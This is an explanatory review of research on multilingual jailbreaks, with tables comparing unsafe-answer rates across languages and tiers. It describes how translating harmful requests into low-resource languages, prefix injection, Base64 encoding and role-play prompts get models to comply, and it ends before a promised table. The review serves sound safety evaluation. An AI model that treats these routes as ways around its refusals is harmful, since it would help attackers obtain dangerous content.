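# Training-data language share as a predictor of jailbreak success

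## Why a request's language can affect whether a model refuses it

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to write new text. ChatGPT and Claude both run on such models. Developers train the models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with fraud or weapons. A jailbreak is an attempt to get a real answer to such a request anyway. Many well-known jailbreaks depend on elaborate wording, such as long instructions for playing a character without scruples. But with some models, a user can get an answer by only translating the request into a language that is rare in the model's training data.

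In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT the same question in four languages, seeking advice on hiding self-harm. ChatGPT declined in English and Chinese but tended to give the advice in Thai and Swahili.

Studies generally find that unsafe answers become more common as a language's share of the training data falls. Researchers usually take this share from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In an initial test of 30 languages, Deng and colleagues found that ChatGPT's unsafe answers rose from about 11% of responses in the most common languages to 55% in the least common. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* and concluded that the gap persists. However, it does not hold for every model. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko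 and Schlag (2026) tested leading open models in up to 60 languages. Qwen3.5-27B gave unsafe answers less than 1% of the time on average, both in English and in translation, while Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct gave them more often in English than in translation.

### How a model learns to refuse

Developers build a language model in stages, starting with pretraining. The model predicts the next piece of text in billions or trillions of examples from across the internet, and an algorithm adjusts its internal connections when it makes errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge and some command of the languages in its data, whether or not the developers planned for them. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and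 Bach (2023) could not tell whether GPT-4 had learned its rarer languages from stray text in the pretraining data or from deliberate training on them.

A base model continues text rather than doing what a user asks, so developers train it further in a second stage called post-training. This stage includes supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's outputs and the training rewards the kind they prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied both methods to OpenAI's GPT-3 and called the resulting models InstructGPT. They had the same architecture as GPT-3 and differed only in being fine-tuned on human data.

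Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. It uses fewer and less varied examples than pretraining, and Deng and colleagues and Yong and colleagues both note that work on it has concentrated on English. A model's ability to understand Swahili and its tendency to refuse therefore come from different data, so it may understand a harmful request in Swahili but not refuse it.

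### What counts as an unsafe answer

To measure this, researchers send a model harmful requests and sort the responses. The usual scheme comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which used three labels: the model refuses, it gives a harmful response on the subject of the request, or it does neither. Deng and colleagues call these classes safe, unsafe and invalid. Invalid responses are incoherent or off the subject. Yong and colleagues describe some from GPT-4 in rare languages, where it repeated phrases, took a request for a computer script as a request for a stage play, or only named the language of the prompt and translated the prompt into English.

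The unsafe rate is the percentage of all responses that comply:

unsafe rate = 100 × unsafe ÷ (unsafe + safe + invalid)

Many papers call the unsafe rate the attack success rate. Its denominator includes invalid responses, so a nonsensical response lowers the rate as much as a refusal does. The labels of Wei and colleagues also ignore quality, so a harmful answer with factual errors still counts as unsafe. They wanted to know whether the refusal had failed, not whether the answer would work.

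Wei and colleagues labelled model responses by hand, as did Yong and colleagues. Larger studies mostly use a judge model, a language model that labels responses as unsafe, safe or invalid. Deng and colleagues translated ChatGPT's responses into English with Google Translate and had GPT-4 label the translations. On their first set of 450 prompts, GPT-4's labels agreed closely with those of human raters, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). This is reassuring about GPT-4's labelling of English text, but less so about the translation step, because the human raters read the same translations.

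### Two ways for safety training to fail

Wei and colleagues wanted to know why jailbreaks work at all, and they proposed two failure modes. Neither is specifically about language.

They called the first "competing objectives". Developers train one model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. Their example is prefix injection, in which the user tells the model to begin its reply with a harmless-looking opening. Training discourages the model from refusing a harmless instruction, so it writes the opening. In the pretraining text, a refusal hardly ever follows such an opening, so the most probable continuation is an answer. On a set of 32 harmful prompts, GPT-4 complied with about seven under this attack. It complied with two when the opening was a bare greeting, and with one when the researchers sent the prompts unchanged. The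 greeting result suggests that the content of the opening matters, not just the instruction to start in a fixed way. However, these numbers are small, and Claude v1.3 refused every time.

The other failure mode is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of input than safety training does, so a model can handle some kinds of input in which it has never learned to refuse harmful requests. Wei and colleagues illustrate this with Base64, a standard encoding that turns data into a string of letters, digits and symbols. They think large models probably learn to read Base64 during pretraining, and that safety training probably contains no harmful requests in that form. With the most effective version of their Base64 attack, GPT-4 complied with about 11 of the 32 prompts and Claude v1.3 with about 12.

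The older and weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only one request. It refused few of the others, if any, since 91% of its responses were unclear, and it also failed on a harmless control question in the same encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo was hard to jailbreak with Base64 because it could not read Base64. Mismatched generalization therefore requires a model that can understand the input but whose safety training does not cover it. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models may become more exposed, since safety training has to cover each new ability.

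This was a hypothesis about models whose training data they could not see, and they call their confirmation of it indirect. They list translation among the disguises that might work the same way as Base64, but they did not include plain translation in their main comparison of attacks.

### From encodings to languages

A few months later, Yong and colleagues described GPT-4's weakness in rare languages as a case of mismatched generalization. Deng and colleagues gave much the same explanation without using that term. In their account, a model gains its multilingual ability in pretraining, and the later safety training fails to regulate it.

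1. The pretraining corpus contains some Swahili. The share is small, but the corpus is so large that the model learns to read and write the language to a useful degree.
2. Fine-tuning teaches the model to follow instructions. This carries over to Swahili, so the model answers ordinary questions there too.
3. Safety training teaches the model to refuse, mainly through English examples. This carries over to Swahili less well.
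4. A harmful request in Swahili then reaches a model that can understand it and usually answers what it understands, but has only a weak tendency to refuse. The model answers.

The argument depends most on step 3, which also has the least support. It assumes that one product of fine-tuning carries over to Swahili while another does not. Wei and colleagues observed such a difference with Base64 but did not derive it from a theory, and Base64 is an imperfect stand-in for a language. A Base64 string looks nothing like English, whereas Portuguese shares a good deal with Spanish, and a model may well have learned to treat a sentence and its translation as nearly the same thing. If so, refusals should carry over at least in part.

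The evidence suggests that refusal training in one language carries over to others, but unevenly. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found that English-only refusal training does not ensure safety in other languages, even for the same categories of harm, and that safety transfers better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech. Neuwinger and colleagues trained models to refuse in 44 languages and saw gains almost as large in languages outside that set. Because safety training can work in languages it doesn't include, step 3 has to be a claim about how well refusal transfers, which seems to differ from model to model.

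If mismatched generalization is right, the unsafe rate should rise as language share falls, then level off or drop at the lowest shares, as invalid responses replace unsafe ones. In a very common language, a model is able to answer a harmful request but has also learned to refuse it. In a language with almost no training data, it can do neither and should produce nonsense, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did with Base64. The vulnerable languages lie in between. Yong and colleagues saw something like this with GPT-4, which gave fewer unsafe answers in Hmong and Guarani than in Zulu because so many of its responses in those two languages were unclear.

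Competing objectives can also hide the effect of language. When Deng and colleagues placed an English role-play jailbreak before the translated requests, the rate of unsafe responses rose steeply in every language and no longer varied much with language share. They guess that the jailbreak instructions dominated the outcome. A study that combines translation with other jailbreak techniques may therefore find little effect of language, even if language has a large effect on the same model when the translated request is sent alone.

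### Predicting unsafe answers and explaining them

Whether a language's share of training data predicts unsafe answers is a separate question from whether a lack of safety coverage causes them. The first is about how well a tester could guess a model's unsafe rate in a language knowing only that language's percentage of Common Crawl. Researchers can study this by measuring many languages, without a theory of why models fail. The second is about whether the unsafe rate in a language such as Swahili would fall if developers changed only the safety training.

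Even if a language's share of training data predicts jailbreak success, that does not show that mismatched generalization is the cause. One reason is that mismatched generalization depends on how well safety training covers a language, while Common Crawl percentages measure how much of the web is in that language. The two are probably correlated, since a language with few web pages also tends to have few people labelling data in it. But developers often disclose little about their training data, so researchers use the web figure as a proxy for both pretraining data and safety training.

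Other factors that vary with language share could also explain its relationship with jailbreak success. Models understand a language less well when there is little text in it, and translation programs and judge models are likely to make more mistakes in it too. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) reports a rank correlation of −0.70 between models' general accuracy in a language and their unsafe rates there, meaning that unsafe responses tended to be more common in languages where models were less accurate. One would expect this if refusals didn't carry over to languages that models know less well, but also if models didn't understand the requests. The same study found English to be among the least safe languages for Anthropic's Sonnet, which neither explanation predicts. Yong and colleagues show how translation gets past GPT-4's safeguards, but acknowledge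 that their result doesn't explain why.

To decide which languages to check first, a tester only needs to predict where jailbreaks are likely to succeed, but a developer who wants to fix the problem has to know the cause, because new refusal data won't fix grading errors.

Besides mismatched generalization, there are five explanations to consider:

- Poor comprehension: the model understands enough of the request to respond, but not enough to register that it is harmful.
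- Bad translation: the program that translated the test prompts changed their meaning, so the model answered a different and perhaps milder request.
- Faulty grading: the judge model mislabels responses in rare languages, where, as *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) points out, unstable text generation can confound a safety score with plain grammatical failure.
- Tokenization: a model cuts text into pieces, called tokens, before processing it, and Lemofouet and colleagues report that fragmented tokenization in some languages makes refusal less reliable.
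- Weak triggering: the model has learned to refuse in a way that could apply to any language, but a request in a rare language does not set the refusal off strongly enough.

Weak triggering is the hardest of these to distinguish from mismatched generalization, and it may be how mismatched generalization works inside the model. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that prompts in low-resource languages connect only weakly to the internal patterns that mark harm in English, but describes its evidence as correlational. In *All Languages Matter* (2023), changing only the prompt, without retraining, cut unsafe answers in Russian from 13.0% to 2.7%. This suggests that the model could already produce at least some of the missing refusals, since a model that had learned nothing about refusing in Russian would hardly have responded to the change.

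## How a language's share of training data is measured

The Common Crawl Foundation downloads and publishes a large sample of the web about once a month. Its February 2026 crawl captured 2.1 billion pages from 45.5 million hosts (Common Crawl, 2026).

A program named Compact Language Detector 2, or CLD2, identifies the languages on each page. It can recognise 160 languages and return up to three for one page. For its published percentages, Common Crawl counts only the language that CLD2 returns first, and it passes only HTML pages to the program. So the calculation is:

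language share = 100 × HTML pages with that language returned first ÷ all HTML pages counted

A language's share of pages can differ a lot from its share of text. A page of ten words counts as much as a page of ten thousand, and a page's second and third languages don't count at all. Common Crawl's 2018 announcement of its language-detection system included a sample record for a page that was 93% Chinese and 5% English, which adds one to the Chinese total and nothing to the English total. Models are also trained on tokens rather than pages, and tokenizer fertility (the average number of tokens per word) varies between languages, so a language's share of tokens differs from its shares of pages and text.

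The percentages also depend on which pages the crawler visits. Common Crawl tries to make each monthly crawl a representative sample of the web, but acknowledges that its data has always leaned towards English. Since October 2024 it has collected addresses of pages in other languages to use as starting points for the crawler. Vaughan (2025), a Common Crawl engineer, reported that 67 people had contributed over 4,700 addresses. The measured share of a language with few pages online may partly depend on whether anyone has submitted links.

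### Shares, cut-offs and the logarithmic scale

*ChatGPT Beyond English* (Lai, Ngo and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT on ordinary language tasks and published the shares of 37 languages in Common Crawl, chosen because it was the main source of pretraining data for GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT. The paper called a language high-resource if its share was above 1%, medium-resource between 0.1% and 1%, low-resource between 0.01% and 0.1%, and extremely low-resource below 0.01%. Deng and colleagues used these classes in their jailbreak tests but merged the bottom two, and the resulting three tiers have become common in later work.

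The table below lists ten of the shares from Lai and colleagues, the tier each share implies, and the tier Yong and colleagues used. A dash means Yong and colleagues did not test the language. Speaker numbers include second-language speakers.

| Language | Share of Common Crawl (%) | Log₁₀ of share | Speakers (millions) | Tier by web share | Tier in Yong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
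| English | 45.88 | 1.66 | 1,452 | High | High |
| Russian | 5.97 | 0.78 | 258 | High | – |
| Chinese | 4.87 | 0.69 | 1,118 | High | High |
| Italian | 2.57 | 0.41 | 68 | High | High |
| Vietnamese | 1.03 | 0.01 | 85 | High | – |
| Arabic | 0.67 | −0.18 | 274 | Medium | High |
| Thai | 0.41 | −0.38 | 60 | Medium | Medium |
| Hindi | 0.159 | −0.80 | 602 | Medium | High |
| Bengali | 0.093 | −1.03 | 272 | Low | Medium |
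| Swahili | 0.0077 | −2.11 | 71 | Low | – |

A widely spoken language can have a low share. Bengali has four times as many speakers as Italian but about one twenty-eighth of Italian's web share.

English has about 6,000 times the share of Swahili. On a linear axis from 0% to 46%, every language from Vietnamese down would fall in the bottom 3% of the axis, even though Vietnamese has more than 130 times the share of Swahili. A logarithmic scale separates these languages because it gives equal ratios equal distances. Each step of 1 in the third column is a tenfold change in share, and the cut-offs at 1% and 0.1% fall at 0 and −1.

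The logarithm also makes an assumption about how language share affects safety. Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange (2024), in *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI*, studied the 24 official languages of the European Union with this model:

probability of an unsafe answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁ × log(language share)))

If β₁ is negative, unsafe answers become more likely as the share falls. In this formula, every tenfold drop in share, whether from 10% to 1% or from 0.1% to 0.01%, multiplies the odds of an unsafe answer by the same factor. Mismatched generalization predicts that unsafe answers first rise and then fall as the share shrinks, which a model with one slope cannot represent. A study that includes very rare languages could therefore underestimate the effect of share among the more common ones.

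Grouping languages into tiers loses more information than taking the logarithm of their share. Bengali and Swahili are in the same tier even though Bengali has 12 times the share of Swahili, while Hindi is in a higher tier than Bengali with only 1.7 times its share. Vietnamese is just above the 1% cutoff, so a slightly different crawl could make it a medium-resource language. The main experiment of Deng and colleagues has three languages in each tier, so moving one of them could noticeably change a tier's average.

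Researchers also disagree about how much of the web is in English. W3Techs (2026), which counts websites rather than pages, puts English at 49.7% of the sites whose language it knows. OBDILCI's *MECILDI V1 First Run on Tranco Series* (2026), which uses a program designed to allow for multilingual sites, puts it at 22% of pages on the million most visited sites. OBDILCI presents this as confirmation of its earlier predictions, so an independent check would be useful. Even if the 22% figure is right, halving English's share is a small change compared with the hundredfold or thousandfold differences among other languages.

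### Different studies, different tiers

Yong and colleagues defined their tiers using a taxonomy that Joshi and colleagues published in 2020, rather than web shares. The taxonomy sorts languages into six classes by how much raw text and labelled data they have. Labelled data is text that people have annotated for training. Yong and colleagues call the bottom three classes low-resource. These classes contain about 94% of the world's languages, and most of these languages have almost no labelled data. The medium tier is a single class of languages with a strong web presence. The high tier combines the top two classes, which have large amounts of raw text and varying amounts of labelled data.

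As a result, Yong and colleagues class Arabic and Hindi as high-resource and Bengali as medium-resource, while Deng and colleagues place all three one tier lower. The two schemes also rank some languages in a different order. Thai has more than twice the web share of Hindi, but Yong and colleagues put Hindi in the higher tier.

Average results for "low-resource languages" are difficult to compare between papers because the term can cover quite different languages. In Yong and colleagues' study, the low-resource languages are Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani, while in Deng and colleagues' study they include Bengali, Tamil and Urdu, which each have more than 80 million speakers and much more text online than the languages in the first study.

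Other studies don't state a rule. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, notes that the field has no consistent definition of a low-resource language. She criticises an earlier study for using Polish and Thai to represent languages with medium or low resources. Polish is in the second-highest of Joshi and colleagues' classes, and Lai and colleagues report that it makes up 1.66% of Common Crawl. Speaker numbers would not settle which languages are low-resource either. Tajik has about 8.4 million native speakers but is in the second-lowest class, two classes below Belarusian, which has 5.1 million.

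The taxonomy uses labelled data, so it may be closer to what developers need for post-training, but it only ranks languages. Researchers can use a language's percentage of the web directly in a correlation or regression, and anyone can recalculate it from a newer crawl.

### What models actually train on

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) uses Common Crawl shares because developers usually don't release a model's language mixture. *MEXA* (2024) points out that Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, is an exception. Meta ran fastText, a language-identification program, on the pretraining documents and published the share of every language above 0.005%. The following comparison uses the Llama 2 figures reproduced in *Getting More from Less* (2024) and the Common Crawl shares from Lai and colleagues. *Large Language Models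 Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners* (2024) infers that Arabic's share is below 0.005% because Arabic isn't on Meta's list.

| Language | Common Crawl (%) | Llama 2 (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.88 | 89.70 | 2 times larger |
| German | 5.88 | 0.17 | 35 times smaller |
| French | 4.73 | 0.16 | 30 times smaller |
| Swedish | 0.70 | 0.15 | 5 times smaller |
| Chinese | 4.87 | 0.13 | 37 times smaller |
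| Spanish | 4.47 | 0.13 | 34 times smaller |
| Russian | 5.97 | 0.13 | 46 times smaller |
| Arabic | 0.67 | under 0.005 | over 130 times smaller |

Swedish and Arabic have nearly the same web share, but Llama 2 trained on at least 30 times as much Swedish. A study of Llama 2 that used Common Crawl shares would therefore treat the two languages as equally well covered. *MEXA* suggests that developers sometimes deliberately reduce the data in languages with non-Latin scripts, and gives Llama 2 as an example. Web share would still be a good proxy if every language except English had been reduced by the same factor, because a constant factor does not change a correlation on a logarithmic scale.

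The tiers don't transfer to Llama 2 either. By the usual cut-offs, English would be its only high-resource language and German would be medium-resource. But *Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners* calls German and Chinese high-resource for Llama 2, presumably because they rank near the top of its list of languages by share of training data.

Llama 2's figures list the language of 8.38% of the training data as "unknown", more than four times the share of all identified languages other than English combined. Some of this data is computer code, but it could also include documents that mix languages, because fastText labelled a document only when its score reached 0.5.

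Developers change the mixture before training by filtering web pages for quality and language, adding books and code, and sometimes repeating text in rarer languages to increase its share (upsampling). Filtering alone can have a large effect. *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots* (2023) examined about 320 million documents from RefinedWeb, a filtered version of Common Crawl that supplied much of the training data for the Falcon models. English made up a larger share of these documents than of Llama 2's data, which means at least nine tenths were in English, compared with under half of Common Crawl.

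Multilingual projects can use training data whose language shares are much closer to the web's. *Apertus* (2025), which describes a family of open models, reports the language distribution of FineWeb-2, a public collection of non-English pages from Common Crawl. Arabic makes up 1.26% of its documents, Italian 4.80% and Russian 13.26%. Removing English from Lai and colleagues' table and rescaling the rest to 100% gives 1.23%, 4.75% and 11.03% for the same three languages. Of the languages in both lists, Portuguese differs most, but its share is only about twice as large in FineWeb-2.

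The Apertus developers used only part of FineWeb-2. For 20 large languages, they kept the best 10% or 33% of documents by quality, and for all others they sampled at random. Russian documents, for example, were selected for quality and Korean ones at random. Even if the exact percentages were known, two languages with equal shares could therefore have text of unequal quality.

Meta has disclosed less about the language mix of its later models than it did for Llama 2. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) cites more than 5% non-English text in over 30 languages for Llama 3, while *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) gives 8%, and neither paper breaks the figure down by language. *Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners* found no published language distribution for Mistral or Qwen. The missing data is a particular problem for Qwen, because a Chinese developer may well use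 far more Chinese text than the language's share of the web implies.

Researchers have tried to estimate undisclosed mixtures from the models' output. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) describes a method in which each model generates 100,000 sequences and fastText identifies their languages. On Llama 2, where the real shares are available, the Kendall rank correlation between estimated and reported shares was 0.77 for the smaller model and 0.80 for the larger. If there are no ties, 0.80 means that the estimate put 90% of all language pairs in the right order. The estimates are good enough to rank languages, but the correlation gives little indication of whether one language has twice or twenty times the share of another. The test also covered only one family of models, trained very heavily on English.

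*Data Mixture Inference* instead estimates language shares from the tokenizer, whose vocabulary depends on which words were common in the text used to build it. Llama 3's tokenizer extends an older OpenAI vocabulary, and the method estimates that 48.5% of the data used to choose the added tokens was non-English, far above the share reported for the model's own training data. Developers can build a tokenizer from one mixture and train the model on another, so this method could badly overstate how much non-English text a model was trained on.

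Language identification causes further errors, which matter most for rare languages. English pages outnumber Swahili pages by about 6,000 to one, so CLD2 would double the Swahili count if it mislabelled one English page in 6,000 as Swahili. Answering a question from García Romero on Common Crawl's mailing list (*Doubt about supported languages in CC*, 2023), Sebastian Nagel wrote that CLD2's developers had not trained it for all the languages it defines. When the GDELT Project, which monitors world news, ran CLD2 on automatic transcripts of two years of a Russian television channel, the program detected 139 languages. Many were presumably mistakes, though CLD2 may make fewer on web pages than on transcribed speech.

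Pages counted as English can contain passages in other languages. If one English page in 6,000 contained a passage of Swahili, these pages would be as numerous as the pages CLD2 counts as Swahili. A developer who kept only English pages would still train the model on some Swahili. This is one of two ways Yong and colleagues thought GPT-4 might have learned its rarer languages, and page counts cannot detect it.

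### The share of safety data

These figures all describe pretraining data. The percentage of safety-training examples in each language also matters, but developers rarely publish it. Llama 2's language table, for instance, covers only pretraining data, not the examples used to train its chat version to refuse.

The two shares probably rise and fall together, since rarer languages have fewer people to label data. Yong and colleagues observe that researchers have built toxicity and bias tests mostly in high-resource languages, such as English, Arabic, Italian and Chinese. Kanepajs and colleagues add that human-annotated data can cost more in low-resource languages, which often need more tokens per word.

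To see why this is a problem, suppose that both shares affect the odds of an unsafe answer:

log-odds of an unsafe answer = α + β × P + γ × S

Here P is the logarithm of the pretraining share and S is the amount of safety data in the language. The coefficient γ should be negative, because more safety data should lead to more refusals. If S rises by b on average for each unit increase in P, a study that measures only P will find a slope of β + γb, which combines the effects of pretraining share and safety data.

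β could be positive, because a model that knows a language better can give more usable harmful answers. A slope near zero might then result from two strong effects that cancel out. β could also be negative, if knowing a language better helps English refusals carry over to it. Unsafe answers would then become more common as web share fell, even if the amount of safety data in each language made no difference. Researchers cannot tell these cases apart without figures for S.

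Llama 3 offers a partial way around this. According to *Do You Know About My Nation?*, Meta optimised and safety-tuned it for eight languages: English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi, Spanish and Thai. The list leaves out Russian, Chinese and Japanese, even though they have more than ten times the web share of Hindi or Thai. Llama 3 should therefore refuse more reliably in Thai than in Russian if safety data matters most, and less reliably if web share does. The comparison is imperfect, because Meta may have added ordinary text in the eight languages as well as safety examples, and the list doesn't show how many examples each language received.

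The evidence from SeaLLM-v2, a model for Southeast Asian languages, has the same weakness. Deng and colleagues found that it gave fewer unsafe answers than ChatGPT or GPT-4 in Thai, Vietnamese and Javanese, which they attribute to language-specific safety tuning. But its developers had given it extra pretraining and extra fine-tuning in those languages, so either could explain the difference. A cleaner test would take one pretrained model and change only the safety examples.

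## Unsafe answers by language: the main measurements

In the two founding studies, both from 2023, Deng and colleagues compared ChatGPT and GPT-4 across the three resource tiers, and Yong and colleagues tested GPT-4 in twelve languages, including Zulu and Hmong. Researchers have since run similar tests on newer models. Many small open models still refuse unsafe requests far less often in languages with little training data, but recent commercial models show a much smaller gap, and some show none.

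### ChatGPT and GPT-4 on MultiJail

Deng and colleagues began with 15 harmful prompts from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. They used Google Translate to translate these into 30 languages, ten from each tier, and sent them to the June 2023 version of ChatGPT. In this initial test, the average unsafe rate rose from about 11% in the high tier to 55% in the low tier. OpenAI's testers had written the prompts to get past safety training, which may be why the rates were so high. With only 15 prompts per language, one answer changes a language's rate by almost seven percentage points, so the pilot is informative about tiers but not individual languages.

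For the main test, they added 300 prompts from an Anthropic dataset of conversations in which people had tried to get harmful output from a model. They picked harmful examples and kept only the first sentence of each. Native speakers then translated all 315 prompts into nine languages: Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese from the high tier; Arabic, Korean and Thai from the medium tier; and Bengali, Swahili and Javanese from the low tier. Other native speakers checked a random sample of the translations. The dataset, MultiJail, has 3,150 prompts in ten languages and covers 18 kinds of safety problem.

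The table below gives the percentage of unsafe answers on MultiJail, with English listed separately from the high tier. For the bottom two rows, Deng and colleagues placed an English role-play jailbreak before each request.

| Model and prompt | English | High tier | Medium tier | Low tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, request alone | 0.63 | 4.34 | 11.32 | 14.92 |
| GPT-4, request alone | 0.95 | 3.60 | 4.13 | 10.16 |
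| ChatGPT, with jailbreak | 72.06 | 81.90 | 81.48 | 79.37 |
| GPT-4, with jailbreak | 28.25 | 40.21 | 37.14 | 44.76 |

When the researchers sent the English requests alone, ChatGPT gave two unsafe answers out of 315 and GPT-4 gave three. Both models gave roughly three times as many unsafe answers in the low tier as in the high tier. ChatGPT's unsafe rate rose by seven percentage points between the high and medium tiers, while GPT-4's rose by only half a point, or about five answers in 945. GPT-4's rate then more than doubled in the low tier.

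ChatGPT's low-tier average also depends heavily on Bengali, where its unsafe rate was 28.25%. Without Bengali, the low tier's average unsafe rate would have been lower than the medium tier's.

Deng and colleagues set the models to always choose the most probable next token. To check whether this mattered, they ran ChatGPT three more times with some randomness in token choice. The tier averages were 5.29%, 12.56% and 16.47% and varied little between runs, so the ranking of the tiers does not depend on this setting.

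The choice of prompts and languages matters more. ChatGPT's unsafe rate in the low tier was 55% in the pilot and 15% on MultiJail. MultiJail took most of its prompts from a different source, used native speakers instead of Google Translate to translate them, and had three low-tier languages instead of ten. So a model has no fixed unsafe rate for "low-resource languages". The ratio of the low-tier rate to the high-tier rate changed less, from about 5 in the pilot to about 3.5 on MultiJail.

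Deng and colleagues also ran MultiJail on some open models, which anyone can download. The chat version of Llama 2 had unsafe rates of 2.22% in the high tier, 4.55% in the medium tier and 1.69% in the low tier. A third of its low-tier responses were invalid, so the low-tier rate is poor evidence of safety. Vicuna had no safety tuning, and translation can remove few refusals from a model that rarely refuses in English. It gave unsafe answers to 57% of the English prompts and 29% of those in the low tier, where most of its responses were invalid.

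### GPT-4 in twelve languages

Yong and colleagues used Google Translate to translate the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, a public dataset, into twelve languages. They sent each translation to the same June 2023 version of GPT-4 that Deng and colleagues tested, then translated the responses back into English.

GPT-4 complied with 0.96% of the 520 instructions in English (five) and 53.08% in Zulu (276). The table shows the unsafe rate for each language, grouped by the tiers that Yong and colleagues took from the Joshi taxonomy. The last column gives the percentage of instructions that produced an unsafe answer in at least one of the tier's four languages.

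| Tier | Unsafe rate in each language (%) | Average (%) | At least one of four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Hindi 6.54, Arabic 3.65, Chinese 2.69, Italian 0.58 | 3.4 | 10.96 |
| Medium | Bengali 13.27, Thai 10.38, Hebrew 7.12, Ukrainian 2.31 | 8.3 | 21.92 |
| Low | Zulu 53.08, Scots Gaelic 43.08, Hmong 28.85, Guarani 15.96 | 35.2 | 79.04 |

The paper's best-known result, the 79% in the bottom row, is the share of instructions that GPT-4 complied with in at least one of four low-resource languages. Yong and colleagues assumed an attacker who tries all four and needs only one to work. If GPT-4 refused an instruction in Zulu, Hmong and Guarani but complied in Scots Gaelic, the instruction counted as a success. The figure is easy to misread as the unsafe rate in a typical rare language.

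A rate calculated this way can't be lower than the rate in the most vulnerable language, and it can only stay the same or rise as the attacker tries more languages. If success in one language were independent of success in the others, the combined rate would be:

1 − (1 − 0.5308) × (1 − 0.4308) × (1 − 0.2885) × (1 − 0.1596) = 0.84

The actual figure of 79% is slightly lower, which suggests that GPT-4 refused some of the same instructions in several languages.

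The combined rate is useful for judging what a persistent attacker could achieve, but it allows four attempts, while the 0.96% rate for English allows only one. It is fairer to compare the English rate with Zulu's 53% or the four-language average of 35%, both of which are still very large increases.

Deng and colleagues made a similar calculation for MultiJail. An attacker who tried all three low-tier languages would have got an unsafe answer from GPT-4 for 22.86% of the prompts, compared with an average of 10.16% for one of those languages alone. With all nine languages, the figure was 27.30% for GPT-4 and 44.76% for ChatGPT.

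GPT-4's low-tier average was much higher in Yong and colleagues' test than on MultiJail, but the difference probably comes more from the languages tested than from the prompts. The two studies found nearly the same unsafe rates for GPT-4 in Bengali (13.3% and 12.7%) and Arabic (3.7% and 3.5%), even though they used different prompts, translators and graders. Their rates for Thai were further apart (10.4% and 5.1%).

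Yong and colleagues also tried the popular English role-play jailbreak that Deng and colleagues used, and GPT-4 complied with 55.77% of the instructions. Translating the instructions into Zulu worked almost as well, though the role-play jailbreak produced more detailed answers. The combined low-resource attack was the most successful on every topic except child sexual abuse material, where the medium tier matched it because of the Thai results.

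### Why the tiers level out under a jailbreak instruction

When the role-play jailbreak preceded the request, ChatGPT's unsafe rates on MultiJail were 81.90%, 81.48% and 79.37% in the high, medium and low tiers. The rate was slightly lower in the low tier because more of its responses were invalid. Among responses that complied or refused, about 82% were unsafe in all three tiers.

A ceiling may be one reason, because a model that already complies with four fifths of requests in common languages can't comply much more often in rare ones. But ChatGPT's rate still had room to rise visibly. With the request alone, its odds of giving an unsafe answer (unsafe answers divided by all others) were 3.9 times as high in the low tier as in the high tier. If that ratio had held with the jailbreak, the low-tier rate would have been about 95% rather than 79%. GPT-4 was even further from a ceiling, and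 the same calculation gives it a low-tier rate of about 67%, compared with the actual 45%.

Competing objectives explain the result better. A rare language can raise the unsafe rate only by preventing refusals. The role-play instructions already override most of ChatGPT's refusals in English, where its safety training is presumably strongest, so a change of language has fewer left to prevent.

This explanation requires the model to understand the jailbreak. When Deng and colleagues translated the role-play instructions as well as the request, ChatGPT's average unsafe rate fell from 80.92% to 58.66%, with the largest drops in low-resource languages. They think ChatGPT did not fully understand the translated instructions.

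Translating the request still made some difference when the jailbreak was in English. ChatGPT's average unsafe rate was about nine points higher in the nine other languages than in English, and GPT-4's was about twelve points higher. Among those nine languages, the unsafe rate with this jailbreak depended little on how rare the language was.

Later studies found that the effect of language can reverse. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, a study of six models in ten languages, English was the safest language overall for plain requests but the least safe when the researchers rewrote the requests as logical formulas. Telugu was one of the least safe languages for plain requests and the safest under both jailbreaks they tried. The researchers suggest that models may be better at following unusual instructions in languages they know well.

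*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) used multi-turn attacks. On most models, they succeeded nearly as often in Afrikaans as in English. They succeeded less often in other languages, but the models also produced more gibberish in those languages, so the lower rates may reflect poor translation rather than stronger refusals.

Some jailbreaks leave large differences between languages. In the ten-language study, GPT-4o complied with 15% of requests in English and 82% in Bengali when an adversarial prompt was placed before the request. Testers therefore can't assume that languages will rank in the same order under a jailbreak as they do for plain requests, or that the differences between them will disappear.

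### Open models

The clearest recent evidence of a gap between tiers comes from Aziz and colleagues, who tested three open models in 23 languages. They used 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each language, all machine-translated from English. Their low tier was Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. A judge model classified each response as a refusal or not. The table gives refusal rates in percent, so a higher figure for harmful requests means a safer model.

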